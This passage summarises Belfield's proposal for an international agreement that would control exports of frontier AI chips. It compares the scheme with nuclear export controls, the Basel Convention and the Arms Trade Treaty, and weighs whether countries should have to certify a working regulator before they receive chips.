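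Belfield borrows from nuclear agreements because frontier AI also depends on scarce physical equipment. He notes that the nuclear goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few governments could therefore enforce the agreement by controlling a few companies. He acknowledges that the idea is less compelling if better training methods greatly reduce the computing power developers need.

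Certification would fix a weakness in both older treaties, which let countries join without showing that they can enforce the rules. A country that ratifies the Basel Convention becomes a full party even if it cannot inspect shipping containers. Under Belfield's agreement, a country would have to show that its regulator works before it received the chips. It would also have a strong reason to keep the regulator working, because it would soon need newer chips.

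The same condition could shut out countries that pose little danger. Half of the newer parties to the Arms Trade Treaty had not filed a report on their arms trade for 2024, and regulating frontier AI is much harder than filing a report. A university in one of these countries might want 50 advanced chips for medical research. If the agreement applied only above a certain number of chips, the university could buy them before its government had built a regulator, but a frontier developer looking for a lightly supervised site would still have to wait.
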